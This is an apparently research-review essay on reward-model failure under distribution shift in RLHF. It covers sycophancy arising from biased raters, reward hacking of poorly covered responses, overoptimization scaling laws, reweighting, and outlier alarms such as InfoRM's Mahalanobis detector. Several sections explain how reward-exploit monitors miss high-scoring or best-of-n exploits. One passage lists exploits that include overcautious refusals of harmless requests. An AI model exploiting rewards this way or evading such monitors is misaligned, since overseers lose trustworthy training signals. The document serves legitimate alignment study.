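A density alarm can wrongly flag a familiar text, because a text that is improbable under the reference distribution can be even more improbable under the new one. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2. An exact density model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is almost certainly a familiar value. A badly wrong model centred far below zero separates the groups better, because it gives higher values lower density.

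Their criticism has limits, since most of the experiments use image classifiers and the authors accept that extensive pre-training generally improves detection. Someone monitoring a policy also has the new outputs, which the methods in their study lack, and can compare them directly with the reference responses without having to guess in advance which way the policy will move. This makes a change much easier to detect, but the two-worlds proof shows that the monitor still cannot tell whether the change is bad.

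An alarm's score also does not reliably identify the kind of change. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that common detectors separated familiar images from several types of unfamiliar ones quite well, but that the scores for those types overlapped heavily.

A model that copes well with shift can also make that shift harder to detect. Li and colleagues observe that designers want a model's predictions to stay the same under harmless changes, such as noise in a photograph. A reward model that handles new phrasing well may treat it much like the old phrasing, which leaves little for an alarm based on the model's outputs to detect.

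### How a feature goes from 10% to 50% of responses

The claim that novelty alarms catch only covariate shift is doubtful for two reasons. These results suggest that the alarms may miss covariate shift. The Sudoku grids ending in 7 suggested that they may also catch other things, which can happen even with a feature that was never rare.

Suppose 10% of the travel assistant's responses give a direct recommendation before training. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula for how this share changes under the ideal solution to training with a KL penalty. Let g equal 1 for a response with a direct recommendation and 0 otherwise, and let w = exp(r/λ) be the weight that training gives to a response with reward r. Then, for a given prompt,

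share after − share before = Cov(g, w) / E[w],

where both the covariance and the average weight E[w] refer to responses from the starting model. The share rises if responses with the feature have above-average weights.

Let p be the starting share, m₁ the average weight of responses with the feature, and m₀ the average weight of the rest. The covariance is then p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), and the average weight is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. With p = 0.1 and m₁ nine times m₀, the change is

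(0.1 × 0.9 × 8) / (0.1 × 9 + 0.9) = 0.72 / 1.8 = 0.4.

The feature's odds start at 1 to 9, and a ninefold increase makes them even, so the share rises from 10% to 50%.

If the feature adds a fixed amount to the reward, that amount is λ·ln 9, or about 0.22 when λ is 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters produce a lead of this size if they choose the direct answer in 55.5% of otherwise equal comparisons. When λ is 0.05, 52.7% is enough.

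The policy does not have to move far to get there. If training changes only how often the feature appears, the KL divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51.

For comparison, the upper bound for choosing the best of four responses is about 0.64.

A per-response alarm may well not go off. Suppose it flags the strangest 1% of the starting model's responses. If its flags don't depend on whether a response contains a recommendation, it still flags 1% after training. At the other extreme, if every response it flags contains a recommendation, it flags a tenth of all such responses, and its overall rate rises to 5%. Even then, it passes nine in ten responses with a recommendation, which is reasonable because one in ten of the starting model's responses contained one.

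A population-level alarm that counts recommendations can easily detect the shift, because in a sample of 50 responses the starting model would produce about 5 with a recommendation and the trained policy about 25. The KL divergence is also the average log likelihood ratio per policy response, so 20 responses from the policy typically favour the new distribution over the old one by about 27,000 to 1.

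But the same reward would also raise the share to 50% if the labels were accurate, and the alarm would fire just as strongly even though the trained assistant gives better advice. And if the company has trained a reward model on wrong labels but has not yet used it, there is no change to detect.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction from an assumption about the target preference, namely that training should never make agreement with false beliefs more common. The least disruptive way to prevent such an increase is to subtract λ·ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing response. In the example, this removes λ·ln 9 and returns the share to 10%. The correction needs no new preference labels, but someone has to know which beliefs are false and recognise agreement with them. They did not test the correction, and they warn that a policy could learn to exploit an imperfect agreement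 detector.

### Where the extra reward comes from

The formula takes the reward as given, so it doesn't explain why the feature earns more. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreement. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons but earns slightly less reward on average, because the responses that almost always lose lower the average log-odds more than the others raise it.

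Their experiments use a procedure called bias injection, which adds a user's mistaken belief to a factual question without corrupting any labels. In one version, the user suggests an answer but admits being unsure. In another, the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks "Are you sure?" Agreement earned the higher average reward on slightly more prompts when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one. The proportion of prompts that rewarded agreement was similar for three public reward models with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so a larger reward model did not remove the problem. A policy also agreed with false beliefs more often after reinforcement learning than before.

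These results show that the extra reward for agreement exists, but not that biased raters caused it. Shapira and colleagues attribute it to the raters in a theoretical argument that assumes unlimited data and exact training. A real reward model might also favour agreement because its labelled set contained too few agreeable falsehoods, a gap in coverage. Shapira and colleagues also note that they used different instructions to produce the agreeing and the correcting responses, so part of the difference in reward may reflect tone.

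If biased raters are responsible, collecting more labels will not remove the effect, because a shared bias does not average out as random errors do. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose prolonged stress among raters as one possible source. In their model, a fraction f of labels come from raters in an altered state, which changes the probability of a given choice by δ, so the average probability moves by f × δ. If the state affects 20% of labels and adds 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points. A 3-point bias towards direct recommendations would be enough to raise their share of responses from 10% to about 55% when λ is 0.05.

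These figures are illustrations, and the paper contains no data on preference raters. Its hypothesis is that strained raters come to favour responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally and put off practical advice. The evidence on working conditions comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, some of whom see violent and abusive material every day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that no one has shown comparable effects among people who rank chatbot responses.

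The hypothesis makes two testable predictions. First, a rater's preference for validating responses should grow with exposure to distressing content, which only a company with records of individual raters could check. Second, trained models should show a validating style mostly on prompts about distress or loneliness, which outsiders could check in public models. Outside tests are weaker evidence, because a company might have deliberately chosen a warm style for such prompts.

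Even the company's records would not be enough to determine which labels are right. They could show that the same person prefers different responses at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon. To conclude that the afternoon labels are wrong, the company would have to assume that rested raters express the target preference better. That assumption is usually sensible, but it does not come from the records. If every rater were under the same strain all the time, the records would not show even this difference.

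### When a single label is wrong by chance

Random error does not always average out in practice, because some responses appear too rarely. A poor response with little coverage in the data can look good by chance, and the policy can learn to favour it. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, call this Type I reward hacking, a term unrelated to type I errors in statistical tests.

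Their example has three possible responses. The data contain many comparisons involving the good response A, but only one involving the poor response C. If A's true reward is one point higher than C's, a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model still prefers C about 27% of the time. When that happens in the only comparison involving C, nothing else in the data contradicts it.

Rashidinejad and Tian study methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They construct cases in which several popular methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), have at least a 10% probability of losing more than 0.15 of true reward on a 0-to-1 scale. This happens even though the best available policy is within a bounded KL divergence of the starting model, so keeping the policy close to the starting model does not guarantee protection. The result concerns data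 that may come from other models, and it does not contradict earlier guarantees for comparisons drawn from the starting model.

The resulting policy could look much like one trained on labels from biased raters, since both would favour a response that should not be preferred. But the labelling rule here is sound, so with 101 comparisons of A and C instead of one, the chance that a majority favours C is below one in 100,000. If the raters shared a bias towards C, the 100 extra labels would make the mistake look better supported.

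A novelty alarm is more useful against chance errors of this kind. It cannot show whether the single label was a fluke, but C's rarity in the reference data is the reason not to trust its score. Rashidinejad and Tian apply the same reasoning in their method, POWER, which relies less on poorly covered responses. They prove that it can compete with the best policy that the data cover well. Combined with a technique that gradually adjusts untrustworthy labels, POWER scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chatbot responses. The guarantee assumes that labels differ from the true reward only by chance, so it does not protect against a bias that raters share on well-covered responses.

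## Which distribution has to match: prompts, responses or both

Whether the data cover a response well depends on what counts as a similar input. A reward model scores a prompt and response together, so calling an input "in-distribution" can mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of "in-distribution"

Suppose half of the travel assistant's labelled prompts are about trips between large cities and half are about trips to remote islands. The labelled responses recommend the train for 80% of the city prompts and 0.1% of the island prompts. The policy now recommends the train in response to an island prompt.

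The prompt and the response are both familiar, since half the labelled prompts resemble this one and about 40% of all labelled responses recommend the train. But the response is novel for this prompt, because only one in a thousand labelled responses to island prompts recommends the train. The pair therefore makes up one labelled example in 2,000.

A user who writes in Welsh produces a different pattern. Suppose no labelled prompt is in Welsh, and the policy replies in English with a common recommendation, as the starting model would have done. The response is then familiar for that prompt, even though the prompt itself is novel. (One can still ask what is usual for such a prompt, because the starting model assigns a probability to every possible response.)

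| What has to be familiar | Probability that must not be small | Train to an island | English answer to a Welsh question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | P(x) | familiar | novel |
| Response | P(y), averaged over prompts | familiar | familiar |
| Response for that prompt | π₀(y given x) | novel | familiar |
| Pair | P(x) · π₀(y given x) | novel | novel |

The strictest requirement is that the prompt-response pair be familiar, because a pair cannot be more common than its prompt or its response. Responses almost never recur word for word, so in practice these probabilities apply to features of responses, such as a recommendation to take the train.

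*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method for best-of-n selection that avoids responses that are unusual for the given prompt. The method trains a predictor network on responses sampled from the starting model, and treats a large prediction error on a new response as a sign that the response is unusual. This requires prompts but no labels. Ideally the prompts would be the ones used to train the reward model, but detection was fairly robust to using others. The method also assumes that the reward model is roughly right about typical responses, which may not be true if the raters were biased.

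### Translating the prompts, the responses or both

LeVine and colleagues changed prompts and responses separately, using one public reward model and a dataset in which each prompt is a text and each response is a summary of it. They machine-translated the English texts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, one language at a time. Then they counted how often the reward model gave the higher score to the summary that people preferred.

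| Texts to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of the energy alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 73% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, over three times as much as translating the texts. The last two rows suggest that the loss did not come from pairing a prompt and response in different languages. Accuracy was about a point lower when the text and summary were both in French than when a French summary was paired with an English text, and German and Spanish showed the same pattern.

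One reason to interpret the gap between the effects of prompt shift and response shift cautiously is that accuracy compares two scores for the same prompt. If an unfamiliar prompt raises or lowers both scores equally, the error cancels, but scoring errors can differ from one unfamiliar response to another.

Translation may also change which summary is better. People compared the English summaries, and a machine translation can garble a good one or tidy up a bad one. Translating only the text being summarized avoids this because it leaves the summaries as people judged them. So some of the 6.6 points may come from preference labels that are wrong for the translated summaries, rather than from mistakes by the reward model.

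Results in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) suggest that this matters. Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on answers to questions from three Reddit forums. Averaged over the forums, a model trained and tested on the original English reached about 73%. A model trained and tested on Korean, Thai or Chinese translations reached 66%, and a model trained on English but tested on the translations reached 62%. More than half of the 11-point drop therefore remained when the training data matched the test data. Translation errors may explain this, or the underlying language model may be worse at those languages. Wu and Choudhury translated prompts and responses together, so their results do not show which mattered more.

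### Confidence and calibration

The calibration column measures whether a reward model is as accurate as its scores imply. When the model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, its confidence in its choice is σ(|r₁ − r₂|). LeVine and colleagues sorted comparisons into ten groups by confidence, then averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. With translated summaries, this average grew from 14.5% to 20%. With translated texts, it shrank slightly, even though accuracy fell.

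They also varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. With light scrambling, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell as well, and the model was even better calibrated than on untouched summaries. They note that it is unclear whether the original preferences still apply to heavily scrambled text. The translated summaries behaved like summaries with about 15% of their words changed.

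A monitor that relied on low confidence would therefore work best on gibberish, where one is hardly needed. A policy in training is more likely to produce fluent text that differs modestly from the labelled responses, and the reward model in this test was most overconfident on such text.

Scrambling the texts had much less effect. Even when every word of a text was random, accuracy fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected, and they conclude that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. This insensitivity may be a weakness as much as a strength. Nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful without the text it summarises, so a reward model that still ranks summaries fairly well with random text must be relying on their style and fluency, and it might also approve a fluent summary of the wrong text.

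### Why a high score reads as familiar

LeVine and colleagues' energy alarm was also better at detecting translated summaries than translated texts, with an AUROC of 73% for the summaries and 63% for the texts. Both results are better than chance but not very useful. They also report another measure which, if defined in the usual way, implies that an alarm set to pass 95% of the English comparisons would also pass about 71% of those with translated summaries.

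A bigger problem follows from the alarm's formula, S = −log(exp r₁ + exp r₂), in which higher values mean less familiar. The effect of a small rise in the first response's score is

∂S/∂r₁ = −exp r₁ / (exp r₁ + exp r₂) = −σ(r₁ − r₂),

which is always negative. Raising either score makes the comparison look more familiar, whatever the reason for the rise. One high score is enough, because S can never exceed −max(r₁, r₂).

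Suppose two ordinary summaries each score 0, so S is −0.69. If a reward exploit raises one score to 3, S falls to −3.05, and the pair looks more familiar than it did before the exploit. Two poor summaries that each score −2 give S = 1.31, so they look the least familiar of the three pairs, even if the labelled set is full of summaries like them.

The formula comes from image classification, where it makes more sense. A classifier has one output for each category, and training raises the "dog" output on pictures similar to the dog pictures in the training set. Any familiar picture should therefore produce at least one high output. A reward model's output rises with how good a response seems, so the many familiar responses that are bad should get low outputs.

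An AUROC above 50% means that translated comparisons tended to get lower scores than English ones, which helped the alarm in this test. But a policy trained on the score learns to avoid unfamiliar responses that score low and produce more unfamiliar responses that score high, and the alarm is more likely to miss the high-scoring ones. This is an inference from the formula, because LeVine and colleagues did not test their alarm on such a policy.

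The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite, which is to track responses with unusually high rewards and weak independent validation. This is a better use of the score, but validation requires a source of judgement other than the reward model, so the alarm no longer relies on novelty alone.

The alarm also needs a threshold, and reward scores have no natural zero. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much this matters in six public reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, 34% to 64% of the variation in scores was between prompts, although human ratings of the same responses showed almost no such variation. A score threshold that kept 30% of the responses to one set of prompts kept 46% to 60% on a related dataset for five of the six models. A threshold on S would probably transfer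 just as badly, so an energy alarm could start or stop simply because users had started asking about something else.

The scale of the scores is also arbitrary, so *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides each reward model's score differences by the standard deviation of its scores before comparing models. An energy alarm would need a new threshold whenever a developer retrained the reward model.

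### Do newer reward models behave the same way?

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested larger reward models on prompt shift and response shift in separate experiments. They compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model is trained to output a score, like the ones discussed so far. An implied reward model comes from DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. Its score for a response is

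r(x, y) = β log [π_DPO(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

so it rates a response highly if DPO made that response more likely than it was under the reference model.

The prompt-shift experiment used summaries of Reddit posts for training and summaries of news articles for testing, with preferences from the same labellers. The response-shift experiment kept the prompts but used different language models to write the responses, and GPT-4 chose the better one under the same protocol as in the training data. Both experiments try to hold the label rule fixed, so they test covariate shift and not systematic label error. The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implied one in both, but the experiments used different tasks and training sets, so they do not show whether prompts or responses matter more.

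In a larger set of tests, Lin and colleagues trained on one preference dataset and tested on five others. The explicit model beat the implied one in 52% of the comparisons on held-out data from the training set, but in more than 90% on the other datasets. With a 2-billion-parameter language model trained on one set of human comparisons, for example, both scored 70.8% on held-out data, but on the other datasets the explicit model averaged 64.1% and the implied model 59.7%. So two reward models that score equally well on familiar data can differ considerably on unfamiliar data. The explicit model also helped more in training. After two rounds in which the reward model chose new training examples for a policy, the policy's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implied one.

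These larger tests change too many things at once to identify a cause. People labelled some of the datasets and GPT-4 labelled others, so the label rule changed along with the prompts and responses. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also acknowledges that the drop in accuracy across its datasets cannot be attributed to prompts, response styles or labelling policies alone, because the datasets differ in all three.

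The amount of training data may also matter more than how closely it matches the test data. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, an explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, reached 74.4% accuracy on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, while one trained on Chatbot Arena itself reached 74.1%. UltraFeedback is about 15 times larger than the Chatbot Arena dataset.

### When unfamiliar prompts do matter

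Experience from a large training project suggests that prompts matter too. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a series of reasoning models, says that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made RLHF unstable or caused training to collapse. The developers therefore took their RLHF prompts from the reward model's training data. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, where programs can check answers more reliably, after finding that including mathematics lowered performance on a mathematics benchmark by 2%. They found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, were more robust to unfamiliar responses from the policy.

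This does not necessarily contradict LeVine and colleagues. They could translate a text and leave its summary in English, but a policy in training writes a new response to every new prompt, so unfamiliar prompts usually lead to unfamiliar responses. Their test also used a fixed pair of summaries, whereas a policy in training tries many responses and learns to repeat those that score well. If the reward model misjudges even a few responses to an unfamiliar prompt, the policy may find them. Rewards for one kind of prompt can also change how the policy responds to others, as one of the later OpenAI cases shows.

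Prompts matter more when a developer compares scores across prompts. Adding a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x does not affect comparisons or best-of-n choices within that prompt. It also leaves the optimal policy under a KL penalty unchanged, because exp(c(x)/λ) multiplies every response's weight equally and cancels when the probabilities are normalized. But it would change which responses a developer selects when scoring responses to thousands of prompts and keeping the top 30% for training.

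Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this kind of selection. From each score they subtracted the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, which left the ranking within each prompt unchanged. The average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale, so the prompt-level part of the scores had evidently carried some information about quality. The correlation across prompts between average scores and average human ratings was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts, but −0.03 to 0.15 when they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction.

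Which distribution has to match depends on how a developer uses the scores. If the developer is ranking two responses to the same prompt, the responses seem to matter most, though the direct evidence for this comes mainly from one older reward model. Training a policy or filtering a dataset requires familiar prompts as well, so the prompt-response pairs have to resemble those in the reward model's training data.

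Wu and Choudhury prove that if a reward model's scores change smoothly, its error on new data is at most its error on the training domain plus a term proportional to the distance between the old and new distributions of prompt-response pairs. They reduce this distance by training the reward model to represent labelled English data and unlabelled foreign-language data similarly. Average accuracy on the translations rose from 62% to 66%, matching the models trained on translated labels. But the bound assumes that the same true reward function applies in both domains, and it measures all errors against that function. The training would also leave less for an alarm based on the reward model's own representation, like the one in the next section, to detect, because it deliberately removes the difference between the two domains.

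### A labelling model that is right by definition

The clearest evidence that familiar prompts are not enough comes from an experiment in which the labels are correct by definition. Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses from a starting model, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against the proxies.

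The prompts came from the same broad collection of instructions throughout, the labels contained no bias or random noise, and only the distribution of responses changed. With more optimisation, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain is approximately

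d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and
d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000.

Unfamiliar responses are only part of the explanation, even here. Suppose the proxy's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the two have equal variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, and only half of the apparent gain is real, even if all the responses are familiar. But under Gao and colleagues' simple assumptions about the noise, the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly. Because it eventually fell, they think responses outside the proxy's training distribution were mainly responsible.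 They inferred this from the curves and did not measure familiarity directly.

Best-of-n selection shifts the distribution of responses without returning any response that is foreign to the reference distribution, since the starting model wrote all of them. With n = 1,000, the selected responses all come from roughly the top 0.1% by proxy score, where the reward model's overestimates are concentrated. An alarm that checks responses one at a time could easily fail to flag any of them.

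Many later studies use a gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers generally make it much larger than the proxy, because real human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. This design is good for studying approximation errors, but it cannot show what happens when the raters are wrong, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

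### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues turn the case for response shift into a correction, the reweighting of old comparisons mentioned earlier. They use importance weighting, a standard statistical method. With π as the current policy and π₀ as the starting model, each comparison gets the weight

w = (probability of the comparison under π) / (probability under π₀).

Writing out the three factors for each gives

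w = [P(x) · π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x) · P(label | x, y₁, y₂)] / [P(x) · π₀(y₁ | x) π₀(y₂ | x) · P(label | x, y₁, y₂)].

The prompt distribution and the label rule are the same above and below the line, so both cancel, which leaves

w = [π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x)] / [π₀(y₁ | x) π₀(y₂ | x)].

Both models are available, so a developer can compute this directly. The formula corrects only the distribution of responses to each prompt, on the assumption that the prompts already match.

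Suppose the travel assistant's share of direct recommendations has risen from 10% to 50%. A recommendation is now five times as likely as before, and a list of options is 5/9 as likely. If other features haven't changed, these ratios are the weights.

| Comparison | Share of labelled data | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two recommendations | 1% | 25 | 25% |
| One of each | 18% | 2.8 | 50% |
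| Two lists of options | 81% | 0.31 | 25% |

The weighted data have the same mix as comparisons drawn from the current policy, but a quarter of the total weight rests on 1% of the data, so a few unusual comparisons can have a large effect. Weighting also cannot supply examples that the labelled data lack. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, for instance, no labelled summary had only two tokens, so no choice of weights could have trained the reward model to reject such summaries.

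If the raters are biased towards recommendations, weighting even makes the reward model more likely to learn the bias, because comparisons between a recommendation and a list of options carry half the total weight instead of 18%.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summarisation and on short chatbot requests, with a public 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. In each round they trained a reward model and then trained the policy on it, with reweighting from the second round on. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold model scored the policy's response higher than a reference response.

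| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and smaller for the chatbot. Only the first row is an average over several training runs. In another summarisation test, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% after three rounds.

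It is less clear how much of this comes from the weights. To limit the influence of unusual comparisons, the researchers flattened the weights heavily. If R is the exact weight above, they used

[R / (0.9 + 0.1R)]^0.001.

This weight can never exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A comparison that has become 10²⁰ times less likely still keeps about 95% of its weight. Some flattening is sensible, but these weights are far from the exact correction. In a separate test with weaker flattening, the win rate stayed between 70% and 74%, compared with 64.4% for standard training. Stronger weights brought no clear benefit.

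The method also changes the KL penalty so that, in each round, it keeps the policy close to the latest policy instead of the original starting model. In a single-run test on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference for the penalty, without reweighting, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three, so most of the gain over two rounds came from moving the reference. Weakening the usual penalty did worse than the full method.

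These results support the view that response shift harms reward models, but less strongly than the derivation alone might suggest. They also cannot show whether the policies improved by any standard other than the labeller's, because in each test the same model provided the labels and judged the results.

### New labels from the same raters

The more direct remedy is to have raters compare the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. Covering a total distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model in each, raises the gold score by β · d · log k over a single round. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Fresh labels reduce the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to unfamiliar responses, but they leave α unchanged, so the reward model still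 makes errors on familiar responses.

The estimate also assumes that the new labels are correct. Gao and colleagues state that their experiments do not capture a mismatch between the labels and what people want, such as when raters choose a response that only looks good.

In the case where the travel assistant's raters are wrong to favour direct recommendations, the policy might also begin to recommend trains to remote islands. The raters know that the islands have no railway, so they would reject these responses, and their new labels would correct this error in the next reward model. But they would still choose the direct answer in 55.5% of otherwise equal comparisons, so the next reward model would give it the same advantage of about 0.22. The assistant would then recommend the ferry, even to users who would be better served by a list of options.

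The effect of further training depends on the KL penalty. With λ = 0.1, this advantage multiplies the odds of a direct recommendation by nine relative to the reference model. If the reference is still the original model, the share of direct recommendations stays at 50%. If the developer moves the reference to the latest policy in each round, as Ackermann and colleagues do, the odds grow ninefold every round, and the share goes from 10% to 50%, then to 90%, and then to almost 99%. Moving the reference makes sense when new or reweighted data have made the reward model accurate near the latest policy, but when the raters share a bias, it lets that bias keep growing.

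Results on the usual checks may improve in the meantime. The reward model agrees with the raters more often on the policy's latest responses because it has trained on similar ones. If the developer also uses the newly labelled responses as the reference distribution, half of the reference responses contain a direct recommendation, so a population-level alarm that fired when the share rose from 10% to 50% stops firing.

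## An outlier alarm in the reward model's own representation

A distance alarm can detect only the differences that a model's internal representation contains, and ordinary training does not guarantee that it contains the useful ones. One answer is to design the representation with an alarm in mind. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward model of this kind. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) added a statistical alarm and tested it on four language models. It reports that reward exploits consistently appear as outliers while normal responses from the same policy do not. This is probably the strongest case so far for a novelty alarm on reward models.

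### Keeping what predicts the labels

An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and response into several thousand internal numbers and computes a score from them. Many of those numbers may reflect topic or phrasing and have little to do with quality. InfoRM puts a narrow, noisy channel, called an *information bottleneck*, between the text and the score.

An encoder reads the prompt and response and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 coordinates. During training, each coordinate takes a random value from the normal distribution that these two numbers describe. A small second network, the decoder, sees only the random values and computes the score from them. For each labelled pair, training maximises

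log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − β · [K(chosen) + K(rejected)].

The first term is the usual one. K charges for information. It is the KL divergence between the response's coordinates and pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single coordinate with mean m and standard deviation s, it equals

½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

A coordinate that is pure noise for every response incurs no penalty, but it carries no information. To convey information, the encoder has to move the mean or narrow the noise, which incurs a penalty. Suppose one coordinate separates two kinds of response by giving them means of +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty is about 0.82 per response. With β at 0.1, which worked best in the experiments, this adds 0.16 to the loss per pair, so the coordinate survives only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than that. (Guessing at random gives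 a prediction loss of 0.69 per pair.) Training therefore removes details that don't help predict the labels.

The resulting reward models generalize better to unfamiliar data. With Llama 2 7B as the base, InfoRM and a standard reward model were almost equally accurate on held-out helpfulness comparisons, at 73.7% and 73.6%. On RewardBench, which neither had trained on, InfoRM scored 68.7% and the standard model 64.9%. The gain was smaller with Qwen 2.5 7B, at 1.2 points. The 2024 paper also simulated annotator disagreement by flipping a quarter of a gold reward model's labels. The gold score eventually fell in training with a standard reward model but kept rising with InfoRM. This tested random label noise, but neither paper introduces a consistent bias in the labels.

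### From a distance to an alarm

The alarm compares the policy's responses with those of the starting model. Miao and colleagues pass the starting model's responses through the encoder and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their representations. For a new response with representation s, the squared *Mahalanobis distance* is

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This measures how far s lies from the centre in units of the reference responses' spread, which can differ by direction.

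Suppose there are only two coordinates, uncorrelated and centred on zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Response A lies at (3, 0) and response B at (0, 2). A is farther from the centre on an ordinary ruler. But reference responses often stray by 3 along the first coordinate and hardly ever by 2 along the second:

A: d² = 3²/2² = 2.25
B: d² = 2²/0.5² = 16.

If the reference representations follow a normal distribution with k coordinates, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. This gives a p-value, the probability that a reference response would lie at least as far out. With two coordinates, the p-value is exp(−d²/2), which is 0.32 for A and 0.0003 for B. An alarm set at 0.01 flags every response with d² above 9.21, so it flags B but not A.

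The *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses that the test flags. If the test flags 60 out of 200, MOP is 30%. An unchanged policy should have a MOP of about 1%.

Real representations are not exactly normally distributed. Miao and colleagues therefore drop the reference responses that lie farthest out, and they apply an extra mapping that makes exploits easier to distinguish. Both steps may change how often ordinary responses cross the threshold, so the 1% setting does not guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate. A clear advantage of the distance over the energy score is that a high reward does not by itself make a response look familiar.

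### What the alarm found

The four policies were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers first fine-tuned each one on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness and then ran reinforcement learning on prompts from the same data.

To find exploits, they asked GPT-4 whether a response was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. One example answers a question about soil for cacti, then gives instructions for moving a succulent outdoors. Another lists some odd Christmas traditions, then gives line after line of good wishes.

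The researchers then plotted where these responses fell, using prompts from 15 datasets for each of the four policies. They report that in every combination, the exploits lay far outside the starting model's distribution and the policy's other responses lay within it. They show this only in plots and don't give rates of missed exploits or false alarms, so it is hard to tell how the alarm would perform at a particular threshold.

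The alarm's reliability depended on both the representation and the distance measure. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers were not a reliable sign of exploits. Even in InfoRM's representation, the groups overlapped under ordinary distance and under the angle between representations in the one comparison reported. A developer can also use InfoRM's encoder to monitor a policy that trains against a different reward model, and the alarm gave its clearest signal this way. MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply when the policy trained against a standard reward model, but stayed low throughout when it trained against InfoRM.

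Miao and colleagues used the alarm in two ways. First, they stopped training when MOP indicated trouble. With Llama 2 7B and a standard reward model, GPT-4 judged the resulting policy better on two datasets than policies trained to the end or with a KL penalty. Second, they subtracted a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that policies with this distance penalty won, counting a tie as half a win. GPT-4 was the judge, and all the policies used InfoRM as the reward model.

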